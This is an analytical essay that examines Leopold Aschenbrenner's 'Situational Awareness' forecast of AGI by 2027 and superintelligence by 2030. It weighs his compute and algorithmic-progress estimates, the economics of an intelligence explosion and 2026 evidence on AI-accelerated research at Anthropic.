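# Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" forecast of superintelligence by 2030

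## What does the essay predict, and how does it reach AGI by 2027?

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence. He thinks that by 2027 AI systems could plausibly do the work of AI researchers, and that they would then speed up AI research. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans at intellectual work, by about the end of the decade.

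Aschenbrenner started at Columbia University at fifteen and graduated as valedictorian in 2021, at nineteen, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. At OpenAI he was on the Superalignment team, which worked on getting AI systems much smarter than humans to follow human intent (*Situational Awareness Chpt 1*, Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2024). OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document; The New Atlantis reports that OpenAI saw this as leaking sensitive information. He launched the series alongside an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The title comes from his belief that only a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood what was about to happen.

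In chapter I Aschenbrenner extrapolates past trends to AGI by 2027. He argues in chapter II that huge numbers of automated researchers could then fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Chapter III covers the obstacles and dangers: building computer clusters that cost up to a trillion dollars, keeping the labs' secrets from China, controlling AI smarter than its makers, and staying ahead of authoritarian states. In chapter IV he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of AGI project, which he calls "The Project". He ends with a short chapter asking readers to consider what follows if he is right.

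Aschenbrenner uses "AGI" to mean AI that can do the work of an expert remote worker, including the whole job of a researcher or engineer at a leading AI lab (an automated AI researcher). Robotics may take longer, and regulation may slow the spread of AI in medicine and law, but neither delay matters much to his argument because automating AI research is enough to start the feedback loop.

In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He later writes that "we are on course for AGI by 2027", but adds that the error bars are large and progress could stall. In an addendum, he is more cautious and places the single most likely year for AGI somewhere later this decade. He seems to take the 2027 scenario very seriously while giving later dates a good deal of probability.

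### Counting the orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner's method is to "count the OOMs", or orders of magnitude. An OOM is a factor of ten, so 5 OOMs is a factor of 100,000 and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. He counts the OOMs of growth in physical compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and in algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less computation. Multiplying the two gives effective compute. A lab with ten times the physical compute and methods ten times as efficient has 100 times the effective compute. Each gain is 1 OOM, and OOMs add because they are logarithmic, so the total gain is 2 OOMs.

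Aschenbrenner took his figures for physical compute from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, GPT-3 (2020) about 3 × 10²³, and GPT-4 (2023) between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. Over the longer term, training compute grew by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. Most of this growth came from spending, since Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, added only 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade even at its fastest.

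Aschenbrenner's rate for algorithmic progress is also about 0.5 OOM a year. He bases it on nine years of image recognition results and on Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. That study of 231 models found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), or 0.45 OOM a year. For GPT-2 to GPT-4, he counted only 1 to 2 OOMs of algorithmic progress in total, because GPT-3 was little more than a bigger GPT-2.

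| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic progress | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | base model to chatbot | chatbot to agent |

Aschenbrenner's best guess is 5 OOMs, but two trends of 0.5 OOM a year give only 4 over four years. The extra factor of ten comes from the larger of his two compute figures, which assumes a cluster costing over $100 billion. He called that plausible and thought the smaller build-out very likely. The period from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027 is also nearly five years, which narrows the gap a little. With 5 OOMs, a lab that once needed three months to train GPT-4 could train a model of that level in about a minute.

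The bottom row of the table, unhobbling, has no number. Unhobbling is Aschenbrenner's word for removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has, for example by giving it tools or time to reason. On mathematics problems, asking a model to work step by step can help more than a tenfold increase in effective compute. On a set of agent tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%, the version that OpenAI released scored 20%, and later training, tools and supporting software raised the score to nearly 40%. He judged the gains from unhobbling to be roughly as large as those from compute or from algorithms, but hard to put on the same scale.

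Aschenbrenner expected the largest gain to come from letting models think for longer. GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning coherently, which he equated to a few minutes of human thought. Months of work would take millions of tokens, about 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more. An earlier experiment with the board game Hex had found that 1.2 OOMs of extra thinking could replace 1 OOM of training. If language models behaved similarly, 4 OOMs of thinking would be worth about 3 OOMs of training, very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A board game is weak evidence about language models, but he was right about the direction. Labs introduced reasoning models around September 2024, three months after the series came out. Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that the new techniques gave the same performance with roughly a tenth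 of the pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text.

### From effective compute to an automated researcher

To translate this computation into ability, Aschenbrenner compares models with schoolchildren. He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler because it could string together a few plausible sentences and barely count to five. GPT-3 was like a child in elementary school, able to do simple useful tasks after seeing some examples. He calls GPT-4 a smart high-schooler because it wrote code, reasoned through competition mathematics and beat most high-school students on their own exams. By this comparison, the models advanced as much in four years as a child does in about twelve. He argues that another jump of the same size should lead to models that outperform people with PhDs. With enough unhobbling, they would work as agents for weeks at a time and could do jobs such as AI research.

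Part of this inference is well supported. Performance on a given kind of task tends to rise predictably with effective compute, as OpenAI had shown for GPT-4 on coding problems across 6 OOMs. But no scaling curve converts OOMs into years of school. A child's reading, arithmetic, attention and planning develop more or less together, so "high-schooler" tells us a lot about a person's abilities. GPT-4 could pass the exams of an eighteen-year-old but could not have run a school newspaper for a week. One early reviewer of the series thought the label overstated GPT-4's long-term planning by about five orders of magnitude, though it seemed reasonable by other measures.

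Aschenbrenner replies that the comparison is "highly imperfect" but informative. He argues that GPT-4 mostly had the raw intelligence, and that most of its failures came from hobbling. He estimates the gap between minutes and months of coherent work at 4 OOMs, close to the reviewer's 5, though the two could still disagree about how hard it would be to close. Aschenbrenner guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) might teach a model to plan and to correct its own mistakes. The reviewer came to think that the forecast depended less on long-term planning than it first seemed, and declined to bet much against it.

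The essay's comparison of AI progress to a child's development is probably best treated as an illustration. Without it, the essay claims that about 5 more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, plus fixes to known weaknesses, will be enough for AI to do the job of an AI researcher. In 2024, nobody had measured how many OOMs that job requires.

### The shortage of training data

Aschenbrenner treats a shortage of training data as a serious problem, since more compute helps only if there is data to train on. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a large copy of the internet, holds over 100 trillion, but simply removing duplicates cuts it to about 30 trillion, and public code amounts to only a few trillion. Labs can repeat data, but after about 16 passes the benefit falls to almost nothing. He concedes that without a new approach, progress would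 plateau despite the investment.

He gives three reasons for expecting a solution. The first is that people inside the labs, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, were optimistic, though they have an obvious interest in sounding that way. The second, a better argument, is that models should gain a lot from studying more as people do. In training, a language model in effect skims a mathematics textbook once at great speed, whereas a student reads a page, thinks it over, tries the problems, fails and tries again. The third is the precedent of AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, which began by imitating human games and became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself.

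The reasoning models of late 2024 were a step of this kind, since they learned partly from practice on problems. Better data has also turned out to matter more than most people assumed. Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may really be filtered, better-chosen and synthetic (AI-written) data. The data shortage remains, though. Nesov calculates in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that the largest models of 2026 still have enough data for their initial training, that a shortfall begins in 2027, and that by 2031 the largest models will need about 15 times more data than exists. These projections rest on many assumptions, but if they are about right, the shortage will begin at the very end of the period that Aschenbrenner's count covers.

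### Have the two trend rates held?

Newer estimates exist for both of the 2024 rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOM a year, which is faster than Aschenbrenner's 0.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same figure for the most compute-intensive models.

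However, the biggest models have not always been the best ones. Epoch AI pointed out in September 2025 that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. At 0.5 OOM a year, they would have used about 18 times as much as GPT-4. GPT-5 probably used less than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI got better returns from post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a useful product. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing power still grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025.

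In 2026 the size of leading models seems to have caught up with Aschenbrenner's trend line. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos with around 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly where Epoch AI's long-run trend would put it. Given Aschenbrenner's range for GPT-4, that would be an increase of 1.4 to 2.1 OOMs in about three years, compared with 1.5 on his trend line.

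Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT studied 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). They found that progress shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 0.5 OOM a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reviews estimates based on training and on the falling price of running models. Both are near threefold a year, which is also about 0.5 OOM. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a single scale, estimates about sixfold a year.

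Some estimates of algorithmic progress fall far outside the usual range. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates only 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. MIRI, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, suggests that the compute needed to match a level of ability some model has already reached might fall 60-fold a year. Ho settles on tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but admits that the number might be somewhat arbitrary. His figure includes post-training, so adding the full gains from unhobbling would count some progress twice.

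Both rates have held, though the compute figure is better established. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which borrows Aschenbrenner's notion of effective compute, conservatively estimates that it grows tenfold a year, which matches his two trends combined. Training a GPT-4-level model in a minute also looks less fanciful than it did. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) counts runs per month, and expects a single Microsoft site to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027, or 7 to 8 a day, from hardware alone. If algorithms have improved a hundredfold by then, as Aschenbrenner expected, the site could train about 750 GPT-4-level models a day, roughly half the 1,440 needed for one a minute.

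### Why this decade

Aschenbrenner thinks this pace can't last, and he expects "a slow slog" after the early 2030s. A company can increase its spending on a model from a million dollars to a hundred billion, but a trillion is close to the limit of what the economy can afford, and after that budgets can grow only about as fast as GDP. Chips have improved quickly because designers specialized them for AI, which they can do only once. Algorithmic progress should also slow once most of the available talent works on AI.

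Aschenbrenner turns this concession into an argument for short timelines. He says our uncertainty should be about how many OOMs AGI takes, and that the world will pass through more than 10 of them this decade, compared with 1 to 1.5 in a decade of Moore's law. He concludes that we are unusually likely to reach the required number soon, whatever it is, and that if we don't, AGI might be a long way off. This is a good reason to give this decade more weight than later ones, but it gives no reason to think that the required number is below 10. Someone who suspects that AGI needs 15 OOMs can accept every step of the argument and still expect a long wait.

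The slowdown may also arrive in stages. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, which will reach their practical limit of about nine months around 2027. On Nesov's projections, the compute for the largest models grows by about 0.6 OOM a year from 2026 to 2028 and by 0.35 OOM a year from 2028 to 2031. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* gives a more optimistic forecast, in which runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP are probably feasible by 2030 and electricity is the most likely constraint. The leading labs can also increase their compute for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, since together they probably use less than half of it, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

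A slowdown in compute growth would probably slow algorithmic progress too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which underlies modern language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so some of the measured algorithmic progress came from training transformers with more compute. Compute and algorithmic progress are therefore less independent than Aschenbrenner implies by adding them together.

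## Could automated researchers fit ten years of progress into one?

A lab that wants more computing power has to wait years for factories and power plants to be built. Algorithmic progress depends instead on people having and testing ideas, work that Aschenbrenner expects AI to take over. In his second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argues that a lab could then run about a hundred million automated researchers and make a decade of algorithmic progress, about five orders of magnitude, in a year or less. He calls this an intelligence explosion, a term I. J. Good coined in 1965 for what would follow once machines could design better machines.

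Aschenbrenner thinks AI research is easier to automate than most science because researchers can do all of it on a computer. He also points out that some of the field's big breakthroughs were simple. One of them, residual connections, just adds a layer's input to its output.

### How many researchers could a lab run?

Aschenbrenner's estimate of how many automated researchers a lab could run starts with tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100, which cost about $1 an hour each. GPT-4 Turbo cost about $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, so a dollar bought 33,000 tokens. At that rate, thirty million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. Aschenbrenner guesses that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. Dividing a trillion by 6,000 gives about 170 million human-equivalents working day and night, which he rounds to 200 million. If the lab keeps half of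 its chips for experiments, it has about 100 million, compared with the few hundred researchers and engineers at a leading lab in 2024.

This assumes that the much better models of 2027 cost no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo did. Bigger models cost more to run, but under the standard scaling laws a model's size grows only with the square root of its training compute. An increase of 4 OOMs in effective compute would make the model 2 OOMs bigger. If half of those 4 OOMs come from better algorithms, and the algorithms make models cheaper to run as well as to train, the savings offset the cost of the larger size. This matched the price trend so far, since GPT-4 cost less in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release.

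Newer figures give a smaller but still enormous workforce. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, not far below the 24 trillion in Aschenbrenner's calculation. But they assume a researcher's working day takes about 500,000 tokens, based on how much models write when they attempt research tasks, compared with only 48,000 at Aschenbrenner's rate. Their central estimate is 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, so the increase would be closer to ten-thousandfold than to the essay's millionfold.

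Aschenbrenner also thinks a lab could trade copies for speed. He cites Jacob Steinhardt's estimate that a lab can replace k³ copies of a model with a single copy that runs k² times as fast. With k = 5, one copy running 25 times as fast would replace 125 copies. Aschenbrenner assumes that models start at about 5 times human speed, and concludes that a lab could run about 1 million researchers at about 100 times human speed.

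That number looks too high. A million researchers at 100 times human speed would do as much work as 100 million at human speed, but Steinhardt's formula implies that trading copies for speed here cuts total work to a fifth. If each copy starts at 5 times human speed, 100 million human-equivalents are 20 million copies, and the trade leaves about 160,000 copies at 125 times human speed. The error matters little because Aschenbrenner expects better algorithms to make the models faster anyway. About a year after the original GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash ran about ten times as fast, with similar scores on reasoning tests.

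Aschenbrenner claims a tenfold speedup in algorithmic progress from a millionfold increase in research effort. The human pace is about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, so the speedup would bring 5 OOMs in a year, about the size of the whole jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but starting from AGI. Whether this estimate is conservative, as he calls it, depends on what else research needs besides researchers.

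### Would they run out of compute for experiments?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and automated researchers would have no more chips for experiments than their human predecessors. Aschenbrenner considers this the most important bottleneck, but he argues that automated researchers could use the same chips at least ten times as effectively.

Part of Aschenbrenner's case is that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. Researchers trained the original transformer on just 8 chips for a few days. With 5 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, a lab could run 100,000 experiments the size of GPT-4 in a year. Automated researchers would also waste less compute, because they could spend the equivalent of months checking the code before each run. Colleagues at AI labs told Aschenbrenner that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects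 by a factor of 3 to 10. Automated researchers might also have better intuition. An intern at a leading lab told him that a senior researcher kept turning down proposed experiments because the results were predictable. A model that had studied every experiment in the lab's history might predict results far better.

The objection Aschenbrenner finds most compelling came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the labs produce most of the algorithmic progress at the frontier. Bradbury thinks this is because the academics don't have enough compute. If so, adding millions of automated researchers without adding chips might achieve little.

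Aschenbrenner answers that only a few thousand of those academics are comparable to lab researchers, that until recently most didn't work on language models, and that they don't know the labs' unpublished methods. He also mentions a rumor that Google DeepMind had far more experiment compute than OpenAI without pulling far ahead. These are fair points, but they mostly show that academia is a poor test. Academics lack both compute and inside knowledge, so we can't tell from their record which one holds them back.

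A formula from economics makes the disagreement more precise. Let L be research labor, C the compute for experiments, and R the total research input that they produce together:

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labor can replace compute. Below 1 the two are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the whole. Above 1 they are substitutes. Set L, C and R to 1 today, then raise L a millionfold and leave C alone:

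| σ | R with a million times the labor | R with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 1,000 | no limit |

This is an illustration, since the equal weights are a guess and the pace of progress may not rise in proportion to R. It shows that the result depends much more on σ than on the exact number of researchers. A tenfold speedup needs a σ of about 0.77 or more, and at σ = 0.8, even a ten-thousandfold increase in labor gives an R of only 11. Tom Davidson works through a similar case in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, with ρ = −0.2, or a σ of about 0.83. In that case, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times.

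Aschenbrenner could reply that L measures only an increase in researchers of the same kind, while smarter researchers would also get more out of each chip. If they used compute ten times as well, C would effectively rise to 10, and at σ = 0.5 a millionfold rise in labor would give an R of 20 instead of 2. His points about bugs and intuition are claims about C, and they are plausible but rest on anecdotes and the opinions of a few colleagues.

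Past progress is also a reason to doubt that σ is very low. The formula treats labor and compute alike, so at σ = 0.5 no amount of extra compute could more than double the pace of a fixed staff. Labs have increased their compute much faster than their staff for years, and progress hasn't stalled. However, raw compute may be the wrong measure. If researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, the number they can run may hardly have grown, because the largest models have grown too.

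Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ using wages, staff numbers, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the labs' ratio of compute to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to researchers. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw compute, which would make chips a minor obstacle, but −0.10 when they counted near-frontier experiments. The second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

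The data can't show which version is right. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it forces the number of frontier experiments to stay constant. The first estimate is also fragile. Using a different measure of chip prices lowers σ from above 1 (2.58) to below it (0.89).

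One of Aschenbrenner's replies also works under only one of the two versions. He says that each tenfold gain in training efficiency gives researchers ten times as much effective compute for experiments. This is right if small experiments are enough, but if experiments have to keep pace with the frontier, better algorithms enlarge the frontier models and the experiments equally, and the lab can run no more experiments than before. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports evidence for the second case, finding that, roughly, the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. The transformer is a partial counterexample, since its advantage grows with scale but its inventors needed only 8 chips.

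### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Even with enough compute, researchers use up the easy ideas first. Aschenbrenner accepts this but thinks automation would more than make up for it. A lab that needed hundreds of researchers in 2024 might need thousands four years later to keep the same pace, but with automation it would have 100 million. He argues that it would be a bizarre coincidence if automation added just enough researchers to keep progress steady.

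But the burst might not last. That depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of OOMs of algorithmic progress a lab gets from each OOM of growth in research effort. Suppose AI does all the research, and better software lets a lab run more copies on the same chips, so the workforce doubles each time efficiency does. If r is 2, the lab needs only about 1.4 times the effort to make the next doubling as fast as the last. It has twice the effort, so each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If r is 0.5, the lab needs four times the effort but has only twice, so progress slows. Acceleration sustains itself only if r is above 1.

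Aschenbrenner makes a rough estimate of r. At 0.5 OOM a year, algorithms improve 100-fold in four years, while quality-adjusted research effort at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. Two OOMs of progress from one OOM of effort implies an r of about 2, well above the threshold.

Both parts of this estimate favor Aschenbrenner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures showing that staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, staff would grow 16- to 81-fold over four years, and r would fall to between 1.0 and 1.7. Not all of those people are researchers, so the true value of r may be higher.

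The larger problem is that the estimate attributes all the progress to labor, although experiment compute was growing too. Suppose that labor and compute matter equally (σ = 1 in the formula above) and that experiment compute grew 100-fold over the four years while labor grew tenfold. The combined input then grew about 32-fold, and each OOM of it brought 1.3 OOMs of progress. During an intelligence explosion only labor would grow, so each extra OOM of it would bring about 0.67 OOM of progress, which is below the threshold even with Aschenbrenner's own figures for progress and staff.

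More careful estimates of r are lower than 2 but mostly above 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, studied three subfields of AI and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, and two of the three extend below 1, the lowest to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort crudely, by counting published researchers, and they warn that the data behind the debate are less reliable than most people realize.

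Chan and colleagues use the average of these estimates to calculate how fast progress would accelerate after full automation, ignoring any shortage of compute or data. The first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, software progress is ten times as fast as at the start. On the same figures, the 5 OOMs that Aschenbrenner forecasts would take about 19 months. This is longer than the one year he predicts, but the calculation leaves out the initial jump from thousands of researchers to millions.

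Some of that speed arises because the averages imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that doubling the number less than doubles the pace, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If it exactly doubled the pace and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

The model also sets no limit on the speed of progress. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so an infinite number of them fits into 19 months. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth of this kind is possible only if the time for one round of improvement shrinks toward zero. If the rounds could get no shorter, progress could still be faster than exponential, but it would probably stop accelerating so quickly. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Aschenbrenner foresaw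 this problem and suggested doing only a few large training runs during the explosion, or using one of the five orders of magnitude of efficiency gains to cut a run from months to days.

Cunningham and colleagues include experiment compute when they measure research effort, and get an r of only about 1. They estimate that for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or chips, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, must raise a lab's research productivity by 15%. A generous reading of the evidence up to early 2026 gives about 9%. They conclude that progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the feedback was getting stronger. This doesn't contradict Aschenbrenner, who expects the intelligence explosion only after AI can do nearly all the work of AI research.

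### A large gain without a chain reaction

Aschenbrenner also argues that even if r is below 1, a huge one-time increase in research effort could produce a lot of progress before the pace slowed to its old rate. He compares this to a country raising its spending on science from 1% to 20% of GDP, which might make growth much faster for decades, though not forever.

The arithmetic supports Aschenbrenner if the increase in research effort is huge. With an r of 0.5, a millionfold increase brings 3 OOMs of progress before the pace falls back to where it began, even if the workforce never grows again. But a shortage of chips would shrink the increase. If a million times the labor is worth only ten times the research input, an r of 0.5 gives half an OOM, and even an r of 2 gives only 2 OOMs. To get all 5, better algorithms would have to keep reducing the compute that experiments need. Aschenbrenner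 answers the compute bottleneck and diminishing returns separately, but together they are a more serious objection than he allows.

He also considers whether another 5 OOMs of algorithmic progress are physically possible. There must be a limit, because 25 OOMs would mean training GPT-4 with a handful of arithmetic operations. But 5 OOMs is only another decade of progress at the recent rate, and he sees plenty of waste left to remove. Llama 3, for example, used as much compute to predict the word "and" as to predict the answer to a hard question. People also learn from a tiny fraction of the data that models need. The human brain shows that much more efficient learning is possible, but it doesn't show that researchers could work out how to achieve it within a year.

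Some kinds of progress may run out sooner than others. If software already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double that use, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. They also think AI might speed up narrow work, such as optimizing algorithms, well before it speeds up everything else. Models can practice mathematics and programming quickly because a computer can check the answers. In biology, they may have to wait for slower, more expensive feedback from the real world, as Chan and colleagues note. An intelligence explosion that is uneven in this way could produce superhuman programmers and mathematicians without producing superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense.

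### Why experts disagree

In July 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held an expert workshop on automating AI research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes two interpretations of the labs' growing use of AI. Some people see it as a sign that full automation is coming, perhaps with a rapid acceleration. Others see it as an ordinary extension of the software tools that researchers have always used. The workshop participants disagreed about how likely an acceleration was, but CSET concluded that automated AI research could be a source of "major strategic surprise".

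Better evidence about what AI can do may not end the disagreement. METR (2025) asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, how likely it was that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

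## Has AI progress followed the forecast so far?

Aschenbrenner predicts a leap from AGI to superintelligence within a year, assuming that AI can do an AI researcher's whole job. In the same chapter, he allows for a slower start because some parts of the job may be much harder to automate than others. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, output could rise at most tenfold. He expects this slower phase to last no more than a few years. He argues that by the time AI matches people at its weakest skill, it will already be far better than them at easier ones such as coding.

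His slower timetable looks like this:

| | What AI can do | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | Almost an engineer's job, with blind spots in other areas | Work goes 1.5 to 2 times as fast |
| 2027/28 | More than 90% of a researcher's job | Progress is more than 3 times as fast |
| 2028/29 | The whole job | Progress is 10 or more times as fast, leading to superintelligence |

The top row is about how fast people work, and the other two are about how fast AI improves. This difference matters a lot when comparing the timetable with the evidence from 2026.

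### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered unreleased models, but METR didn't test them itself. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

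Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

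The true uncertainty is wider than that interval, which covers only the error in each model's score, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains. Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

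The scores could also reflect a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could suggest a one-time gain from Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. A forum user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast also fits well. This informal exercise uses only a handful of points, but it suggests that the lasting acceleration could be somewhat smaller than 1.9.

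METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. But other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI, and one researcher there said hiring was probably the biggest reason for it.

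Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR could say which conclusions depended on hidden evidence, but it said readers have to trust its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

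In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below 2, close to the 1.97 that METR calculated from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

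### Why faster work is not the same as faster progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if staff were right, progress could be only twice as fast, because it depends on more than people's work.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much research work would have to speed up to double the growth in effective compute from 1 OOM a year to 2. Researchers mainly speed up algorithmic progress, which supplies half of that growth by Aschenbrenner's count. If physical compute keeps growing at 0.5 OOM a year, algorithmic progress has to rise from 0.5 to 1.5, three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

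If labor and experiment compute matter equally (σ = 1 in the earlier formula), labor has to rise by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also run out sooner when progress is faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor. Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers roughly 10 times as fast.

Cotra's figure is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because her figure comes from METR's twofold estimate and a very simple model, and small changes to either would change it a lot. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the gain, the same calculation gives a labor speedup of a little over 2 times, before allowing for ideas running out. If overall progress is 1.1 times as fast, the bottom of METR's range, the speedup is about 1.3 times.

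Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives another estimate, based on code output. It reports that the company's engineers each contributed 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

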